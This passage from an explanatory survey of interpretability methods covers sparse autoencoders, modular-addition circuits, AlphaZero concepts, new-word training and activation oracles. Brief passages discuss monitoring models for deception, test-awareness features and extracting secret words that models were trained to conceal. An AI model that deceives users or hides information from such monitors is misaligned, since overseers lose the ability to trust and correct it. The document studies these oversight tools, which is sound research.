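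Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, think the problem goes beyond the details of training. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, they distinguish features of the activations, which summarize their statistical patterns, from features of the model, which its later computations use. An SAE trained on one layer learns only from that layer's activations.

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds in a model's activations can differ from the features the model uses. The training data may contain a pattern that the model has never learned to use, and the activations will still contain it because they are calculated from the data. A model might also represent red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, with later layers that use color and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn the four combinations, because then only one feature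 has to be active at a time instead of two.

A third example is a layer of ten neurons used only to approximate the square of a number. The next step uses a single direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum of neurons that approximates the square. The nine perpendicular directions have no effect on the output. Identifying the direction that matters requires the weights that come after the layer, because nothing in the activations distinguishes it.

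One of several replies in the comments on the post was that researchers can change a feature and observe the output, which should expose patterns the model doesn't use. The Apollo researchers accept that this gives some evidence, but a direction close to the one a model uses would pass the same test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that an intervention on part of activation space can have the intended effect and still give a misleading picture of how the model produces its behavior.

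Another commenter argued that the mismatch often doesn't matter. "Red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red in the example, so their combined effects reveal the effect of red. On this view, a model has no human concepts, and the researcher's task is to translate its states into terms people understand. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defense would work for raw neurons, which contain all the information and have no reconstruction error. The commenter answered that people can't read raw neurons.

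The two sides are judging SAEs for different purposes. Apollo's objection is strong against the claim that an SAE finds the structure a model uses. It is weaker against using SAEs to help explain a model, where a readable description may be good enough even if it divides things up differently from the model. Templeton and colleagues' results lend some support to both sides. They gave Sonnet a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels", and switched off the active features one at a time. The two that mattered most for the answer "sad" stood for wanting to be alone and for sadness. The features with the highest average activity included less informative ones for the word "alone" and for "be" in phrases like "want to be". The dictionary contained features that affected the answer, but finding them required checking their effect on the output.

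The Apollo researchers favor methods that use more information about the computation. The substitute model in the Dallas test is a step in this direction, since its features have to reproduce what the MLPs do and not only copy a set of activations. The researchers expect standard versions of such methods to have similar problems, and they were working on splitting up a model's weights directly. They also concede that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

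### SAEs in 2026

A practical way to test SAE features is to compare them with simpler tools. In a small comparison, Templeton and colleagues took the few prompts they had used to identify some of their features and built a direction for each feature by subtracting the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive examples. They could not interpret any of these directions from the texts that activated them, and in most cases steering with them failed where steering with a feature had worked. They warn that this result applies only when examples are scarce, and someone building a probe would normally use many more.

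Later results were less favorable. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and lowered the priority of SAE research, according to the title of a progress update cited in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Researchers who still recommend SAEs may be recommending them for a narrower use. A position paper at a major machine learning conference in 2026, cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), is titled "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns".

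The clearest advantage of SAEs over probes is that nobody has to guess the concept in advance. Templeton and colleagues note that an SAE would not have assumed that Othello-GPT represented the board as black and white. But avoiding a wrong assumption doesn't guarantee finding the right features, and SAEs reportedly missed most of the board in that network.

Anthropic still uses SAEs in this exploratory way. Its researchers typically start from a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for active features that might explain it, such as distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use these features as probes on other transcripts. *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of Anthropic's preliminary results from June, describes two difficulties. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of those features concern syntax or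 particular words irrelevant to safety.

One attempted remedy is to average the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before training the SAE. The researchers tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. In one test conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature stood for wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary features and 74% with the averaged ones. The ordinary features often contained specific words from the turn, which made the turn easier to identify but described it less well.

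## Explaining a modular addition network in mathematics

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to attach words to directions. For a few small networks, they have instead written formulas for the computation. Before the Othello study, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave such formulas for a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113.

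Numbers modulo 113 run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 20 makes 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They encoded each number as an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input showed that 8 comes after 7. The network first memorized the training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

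### Adding by rotating

According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network represents each number *a* as an angle *wa*, using the two values cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. At frequency 1, the numbers go around a circle in order. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next covers 14/113 of the circle. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

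The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

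Adding 9 and 5 modulo 12, as on a clock, illustrates the arithmetic. At frequency 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270 degrees and 5 becomes 150 degrees. Their cosines are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87 for the sum, which correspond to 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 both score 0.87.

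A second frequency widens the gap. At frequency 5, each hour is 150 degrees, so the answer 2 still scores 1, while 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores for both frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbors, and 1 for the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are now 0 and 4. A second frequency matters more for the network than for a clock, because modulo 113 a single frequency always gives two wrong answers a score of 0.998.

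### Testing the formulas

Nanda and colleagues found this by applying a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, rather than by labeling neurons. They had noticed that the activity went up and down regularly as the inputs changed. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the table that turns tokens into vectors, and later layers used five of these.

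The researchers then replaced parts of the network with the formulas and measured the effect on the loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct answer a lower probability. A formula with a single frequency fitted each of 433 of the 512 MLP neurons well. Replacing these neurons' activity with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially, but removing everything except the five frequencies lowered it by 70%.

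They also tested the ten directions in the MLP activations that carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. The loss halved when they kept only these directions. When they removed these directions instead, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues also used the formulas to measure how well the network would do at each stage of training if it had only the five frequencies. The network was already developing the rotation method between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but its performance on unseen pairs barely changed during that time, so someone who looked only at its answers would have missed this development.

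### A clock or a pizza

Similar networks may add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and called the method above the Clock. It requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention so that it did not vary with the input, they found another method, the Pizza, which averages the two points on the circle.

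On a clock face, the point halfway between 9 and 5 lies toward 7. For every pair of hours that adds up to 2 modulo 12, the midpoint lies on the line through 7 and 1, so the network can compute the answer from which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite hours because their midpoint is always the center of the clock. For example, 2 and 8 have the same midpoint as 3 and 9 but a different sum.

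The researchers used this weakness to tell the methods apart. The Pizza formula, which predicts lower scores for inputs that are nearly opposite on the circle, explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. The network's accuracy fell to 32.8% when the researchers kept only one of its circles, but was 91.4% with three, because inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, and some of the others arranged them along a line.

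Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later disputed this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined Zhong and colleagues' own trained networks, looking at all the neurons of one frequency together. The inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

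If they are right, the original account is roughly right about the angles and the final scores but wrong about how the network combines the inputs. The ablations would probably not have exposed this error, because both methods produce waves in *a* + *b* at the same frequencies. The mathematical explanation has the same problem here as the label "Texas" had in the Dallas test.

The networks may still have something in common at a more abstract level. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares all these methods to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of numbers close together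 on its circle, and only the correct answer is in all the groups. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm, so whether two networks "do the same thing" depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

### Are rotations human concepts?

In a broad sense, this explanation maps the network to human concepts. People already have the concepts "rotation" and "frequency", at least if they have studied trigonometry. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as representing numbers as rotations and composing them. But the explanation uses no everyday concepts, and the network, unlike a chatbot asked how it adds, produced no description of its own method.

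Checking the account also required very little vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues compared the 113 scores that the formulas predict for each of the 12,769 pairs with the network's actual scores. The predictions explained 95% of the variation, and calculating that figure did not require the word "rotation".

Human knowledge mattered more in deciding where to look, as later work on modular multiplication shows. Networks that had learned to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this appearance to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition but not multiplication.

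The better choice works because multiplying powers of the same number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Ordering the numbers by exponent instead of by size reveals a few clear frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents. This resembles the change from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT, except that here the better terms came from number theory. If a network's method matched no mathematics that anyone had thought to try, the network might still look like noise.

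### How Claude keeps track of line length

Geometry can also explain part of what a commercial language model does. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in the Dallas test, determines when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. Haiku has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input tokens carry no character counts.

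The researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions of the residual stream. The position along the curve gave the count. When the researchers replaced the part of Haiku's activations in these six dimensions with the average for a different count, Haiku changed its prediction about where the line should end.

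The curve makes it easy to compare the count with the line width. Haiku represents the width on a second curve, and an attention head rotates the two so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Their dot product is then largest when the line is nearly full, much as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) is largest at the correct answer. If both were points on a straight line, the dot product would multiply them and keep growing, with no peak to mark the end of the line. One head alone would not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so Haiku combines several heads with different offsets.

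The account also led to a successful test. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, but in records of code changes they attend to the string "@@". When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary text, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted Haiku's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

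This explanation still depended on labels. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and interventions alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for the wrong quantities. A linear probe can predict the character count very accurately, but its success does not show that the representation is curved. Dictionary features helped them make progress. Ten features responded to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters, which suggested that they were pieces of something continuous.

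The curve replaced a complicated account of many interacting features with a simpler one. But to draw it, the researchers had to sort activations by number of characters, a quantity people already understand. They warn that this is difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale, and they used only features to explain how Haiku chooses the next word. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* looks for the same structure in open models and compares position features with their automatically written labels to find where the labels are wrong.

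### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

Another way to judge an explanation is to use it in a proof about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

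Someone could prove a network's accuracy without knowing any of this by running it on all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation helps if it makes the proof shorter. For example, because of how attention averages its inputs, the network is certain to be right on the input 5, 20, 60, 9 if it is right on every sequence that ends in 9 and contains only 60, 9 and 5, or only 60, 9 and 20. The proof therefore needs to cover only sequences with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs also treat many small numbers together, which works because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

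The proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. If the network could get any case in a group wrong, the whole group counts as wrong. Each explanation thus gets two scores, the accuracy it guarantees and the amount of computation the proof takes.

| Proof | Knowledge of the mechanism | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
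| Check at most three different numbers | Separate parts of the network | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Treat small numbers together | How attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually stronger for networks that matched the simplified account of attention more closely. The guarantee is therefore a rough measure of faithfulness, and a computer can calculate it without labels for the network's parts. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for judging the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

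The main obstacle is noise, the small errors introduced by simplifying each of the matrices that determine attention. These errors mostly don't build up in the real network, but unless someone can explain why, a proof has to assume that they build up in the worst possible way. That assumption makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. If so, part of the reason a network works may have no compact description in words or in mathematics.

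### Detecting a change without describing it

Anomaly detection requires even less explanation of the model. Researchers record a model's activations on trusted data, measure how much these normally vary, and flag new activations far outside that range. The aim is to notice when a model gives a familiar kind of answer for an unfamiliar reason, even if nobody can describe the reason. Sharkey and colleagues think this could work without detailed descriptions of each mechanism, but it would require a reliable way to tell mechanisms apart. Current dictionaries identify active features rather than active mechanisms. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks, and the researchers consider the approach potentially useful only where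 the stakes are low. An alarm would also not show whether the model had started to deceive its users or had merely met an unusual topic.

### What a person still has to supply

A person can't learn what a computation is about, or whether it matters, from a formula or an alarm. The rotation formulas would fit equally well if the 113 tokens stood for positions on a wheel, so the researchers have to supply the fact that they stand for numbers. A proof of accuracy also needs a precise definition of a correct answer. "Return the largest number" has one, but someone would first have to turn the human concept in "don't mislead the user" into something a program can check.

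Of the results here, the line-length study goes furthest toward large models, since it examines Haiku, a commercial product, but it covers one narrow skill. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover one-layer networks without MLPs, and Nanda and colleagues stress how much manual work even their small network took. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometry in another type of network, an image generator, but the task was still modular addition.

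## Teaching chess players concepts taken from AlphaZero

Researchers could explain the modular addition networks because the mathematics they needed already existed. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is harder to explain. It learned by playing itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any person. Probes can read many human chess concepts from its network, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), but some of its strength may come from ideas that chess players don't have.

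In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such ideas and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps its learner solve new problems, and they assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations.

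### Finding directions in AlphaZero's preferences

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores possible continuations. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 points in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, so the different choices probably reflected ideas AlphaZero learned late in training. In each position, the researchers compared the line of play the search chose with lines it rated lower.

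AlphaZero might prefer a line because it increases some concept, such as how active the pieces are. A direction *v* for that concept should then give the preferred line the higher score after every move *t*:

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation in the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation in the other. If the concept is something the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps most entries at zero. Finding this vector is a convex optimization problem, so a computer can't get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

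Suppose activations have three entries, and the preferred line differs from the other by (1, 0.5, 0) after the first move and by (2, −1, 1) after the second. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose also that the preferred line must score at least 1 higher. The solution is *v* = (1, 0, 0), which gives score differences of 1 and 2.

To choose which layers to study, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from grandmasters' games through the network. They picked two late layers in which the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more independent directions than those from grandmasters' games. In one of these layers, the counts were 8,269 and 7,857.

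### Filtering out useless and familiar concepts

The method produced many directions, including some for familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. For each direction, Schut and colleagues searched for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and used them as examples of the concept.

They first checked whether another network could learn from these examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the examples. The researchers trained it to imitate the teacher on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. After 50 passes through a small set, the student reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Filtering the concepts this way removed 97.6% of them.

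Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less. But the students trained on a concept's examples also did better in random positions, so some of their improvement was not specific to the concept. The examples may simply have been good training material.

The second filter was for novelty. The researchers summarized the activations from human games and from AlphaZero's games as two sets of basis directions, then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set:

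novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this score was positive for every number of basis directions they tried. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original ones. The score measures whether an idea is missing from human games, but players might know an idea and avoid it because it looks too risky.

### Testing four grandmasters

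All four grandmasters had won world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two players got the same set of concepts. The players first tried the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last stage. They never showed the players a label for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

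| Player | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Schut and colleagues give the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would fit 7 of 16. Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. This looks too small, because results this spread out imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be well above zero, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

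The paper describes no control group, which is the larger problem. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players who routinely search for such moves are less susceptible to the effect. To test for this, a second group could have studied AlphaZero's play in random positions, as some of the student networks did. The researchers call their result a proof of concept, and a study of four players can't establish much more than that.

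### What the players learned

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it farther up the board, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king. White could later give up the queen (usually valued at 9 points) for a knight and a bishop (6 points together) and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would have had a losing position.

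In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a slow queen move to prepare a pawn advance near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, but after studying the solutions improved from zero out of four to two out of four on puzzles for this concept.

Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims. They concede that it is unclear exactly what the examples have in common. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for labeled concepts and found links to "space" and "recapture". These links relate the concept to familiar ideas but do not define it.

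The study didn't show whether the players had gained a concept, rather than a skill or only familiarity with some examples. The final puzzles were new, so the players can't have remembered the answers. But to show that they had the concept, they would have had to recognize which unfamiliar positions it applied to, and the study didn't test that. It tested whether they could find good moves, which is closer to a skill, and a player can do that without a definition of the concept.

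The players may also have learned a skill more general than any one concept. A player who had simply become more willing to consider slow, strange-looking moves would have improved on many of these puzzles. Training players on one concept and testing them on another would help separate the two explanations. The students also improved in random positions, which is a reason to take the more general explanation seriously.

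The study still shows that researchers can find a direction, test its usefulness on another network and teach from its examples without having a word for it. In practice, though, a direction that nobody can describe is hard to discuss, combine with other ideas or recognize as dangerous.

### Training a new word

Hewitt and colleagues think new words would help here. In a position paper on vocabulary, which shares an author with the chess study, they argue that a good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. It also combines with other words, so a user could ask for an answer that has some machine quality "but make it short". A new word may also guard against confirmation bias. OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling it "sentiment-M", for the machine's version, would have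 reminded people that it might differ from what they mean by sentiment.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough, but they point out how awkward conversation would be without a word like "house". This makes their conclusion weaker than their title. If a paragraph of ordinary English can express a machine concept, a new word makes the concept easier to use but is not strictly necessary for understanding it.

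To teach a language model a new word, researchers add it to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, the vector that represents the word in the network's input. Each training example consists of a prompt containing the word, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Because all other weights stay fixed, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In the length experiment, researchers replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Google's open model Gemma never met these limits with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word.

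For the diversity experiment, they trained a new word on examples in which a stronger model gave a different answer after seeing its earlier ones. They asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the right number within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so even 100 tries gave it only about a 20% chance. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and its chances rose sharply.

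Both experiments teach a human concept to a machine, so they are evidence about control more than about understanding. In a third experiment, the researchers started from the machine's concept, training a word for "good" on the answers that Gemma rated highest and lowest. When they used this word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. Gemma refused on safety grounds when asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest. This reveals something about Gemma's standards, but people learned it by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary English.

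### Asking a model to define the word

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) used only examples to train new words in Gemma for seven simple qualities, such as flattery, brevity and wrong answers. They then asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma's definition of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

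A model might make up such a description, so the researchers put the description into the prompt in place of the new word and measured the effect:

share of gap closed = (score − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

The ordinary score is for Gemma's usual answers, and the training score is for the examples used to teach the word. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the two scores, and long descriptions closed 83%. Gemma's first single-word synonym closed only 25%. For these qualities, a paragraph of existing words worked nearly as well as a new word, which supports the objection that Hewitt and colleagues tried to answer.

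But a description can produce the right behavior without giving the right meaning. The long description for wrong answers was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, use random words and leave sentences incomplete. It closed 127% of the gap, so Gemma's answers were even worse than those in the training data, yet a reader might not guess from it that the word stood for incorrect answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, produced these long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and it may sometimes have drawn on how those answers were written rather than on the meaning they gave for the word.

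Gemma offered a stranger synonym, "lack", for a new word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4, though that model had never been trained on the new word. The researchers call this a machine-only synonym. People can see that "lack" shortens answers, but its English meaning doesn't tell them why, so even an explanation in English may not mean to a person what it means to a model.

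### Could some machine concepts be beyond people?

The AlphaZero study started from concepts that people lacked but might learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish these from alien concepts, which a model relies on but people could not understand with any amount of effort or translation. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that networks that generalize make little use of alien concepts. In the strong version, people given all the time, notes and tools they need can understand everything important to such a network's behavior, and in the weak version they can understand most of it.

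The idea resembles the result that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps a mind that can understand explanations at all can likewise understand any other mind of the same class. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define these classes or argue that the principle is true, but they call on others to state it precisely and try to prove it.

They do argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak version. They define the field as seeking causal explanations that match a model's computation at each stage, and an explanation is supposed to give someone understanding. If most of the important stages involved alien concepts, researchers could still print every number and predict every output by running the network, but they could not understand why the network produced those outputs. Methods that don't aim to explain the network to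 a person, such as anomaly detection, could still work.

The chess result gives the principle only limited support. Schut and colleagues selected concepts that another network could learn quickly, so they tested some of the most teachable candidates. Some of the 97.6% they removed were familiar or useless, so a concept's removal doesn't show that it was alien. They also searched only for concepts that correspond to a single direction with few nonzero entries.

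Evidence against the principle is also hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien, but the result shows only that they are unfamiliar, because the first Othello-GPT probes also did badly until researchers tried "mine" and "yours".

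The principle would face a more serious challenge if expert players repeatedly failed, in controlled studies, to learn a concept that a model clearly relies on and other networks learn easily. A defender could still answer that the players needed more time or a better explanation. It would be harder to dismiss a proof that some network's method has no description short enough for a person to follow. Gross and colleagues' suspicion about noise in their small networks suggests this may be possible, but noise may not count as "important" behavior. The principle will be difficult to refute until someone defines "important" and the classes of minds.

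The grandmasters made some progress toward understanding AlphaZero's concepts, if finding its moves counts as understanding. But neither they nor the researchers can yet explain why those moves belong together, which a stricter definition of understanding would require.

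## Translating activations into English with natural language autoencoders

Dictionary features and AlphaZero's concept directions come without descriptions, so someone has to find one for each. Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations in English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built models that answer questions about activations. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without being given a question.

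### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that accepts activations as part of its prompt. The prompt might contain two placeholders followed by "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, after the oracle's second layer, the researchers add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h*:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v*/‖*v*‖

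This rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so that activations from different sources all arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers. Some are about the instructions a model received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest are about which words come just before or after the passage that the activations came from.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 versions of Gemma, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

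The main worry about such results is text inversion, in which an oracle might work out the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text alone. If it recovers the words "a wonderful film", it can call a review positive without learning anything about how the model processes it.

To test for this, the researchers trained models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave them only the words "My name is" and a name. The text doesn't mention facts such as the person's favorite food, so the oracle can't get them by text inversion. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these facts correctly, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35%. The oracles recovered some information that wasn't in the text, but not reliably. The open models themselves got over 80% right when asked directly.

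Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, designed training questions that make text inversion harder. They gave the oracle activations from only the first part of a model's written reasoning, then asked about the second part. This improved the oracles more than any other change they tried, but the oracles still often invented details. Sampling several answers helps filter these out. On one secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained.

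An oracle can also learn to omit a concept. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models with a secret word, expecting that the oracles might specialize in those models. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the ordinary model named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%, though probes could still find the word inside them. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

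### A round trip through English

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need these questions because they use the activation itself as the answer to check against. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models, both adapted from the model under study.

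The process starts with an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, rescaled to length 1. The first model, the verbalizer, receives a prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with *h* in place of one word's embedding. It writes a description *z* of a few short paragraphs. The second model, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z*, and a final linear step turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

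loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor never receives *h*, so it has to get any information about a particular activation from the description.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and doing no better than guessing the average gives 0.

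Two plain copies of the model can't do this at first. The verbalizer has never received a later-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text, without seeing the activations, and writes down its guess at what a language model would have to be "thinking about" to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

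Training then switches from Claude's guesses to reinforcement learning. For the open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the original activations more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions.

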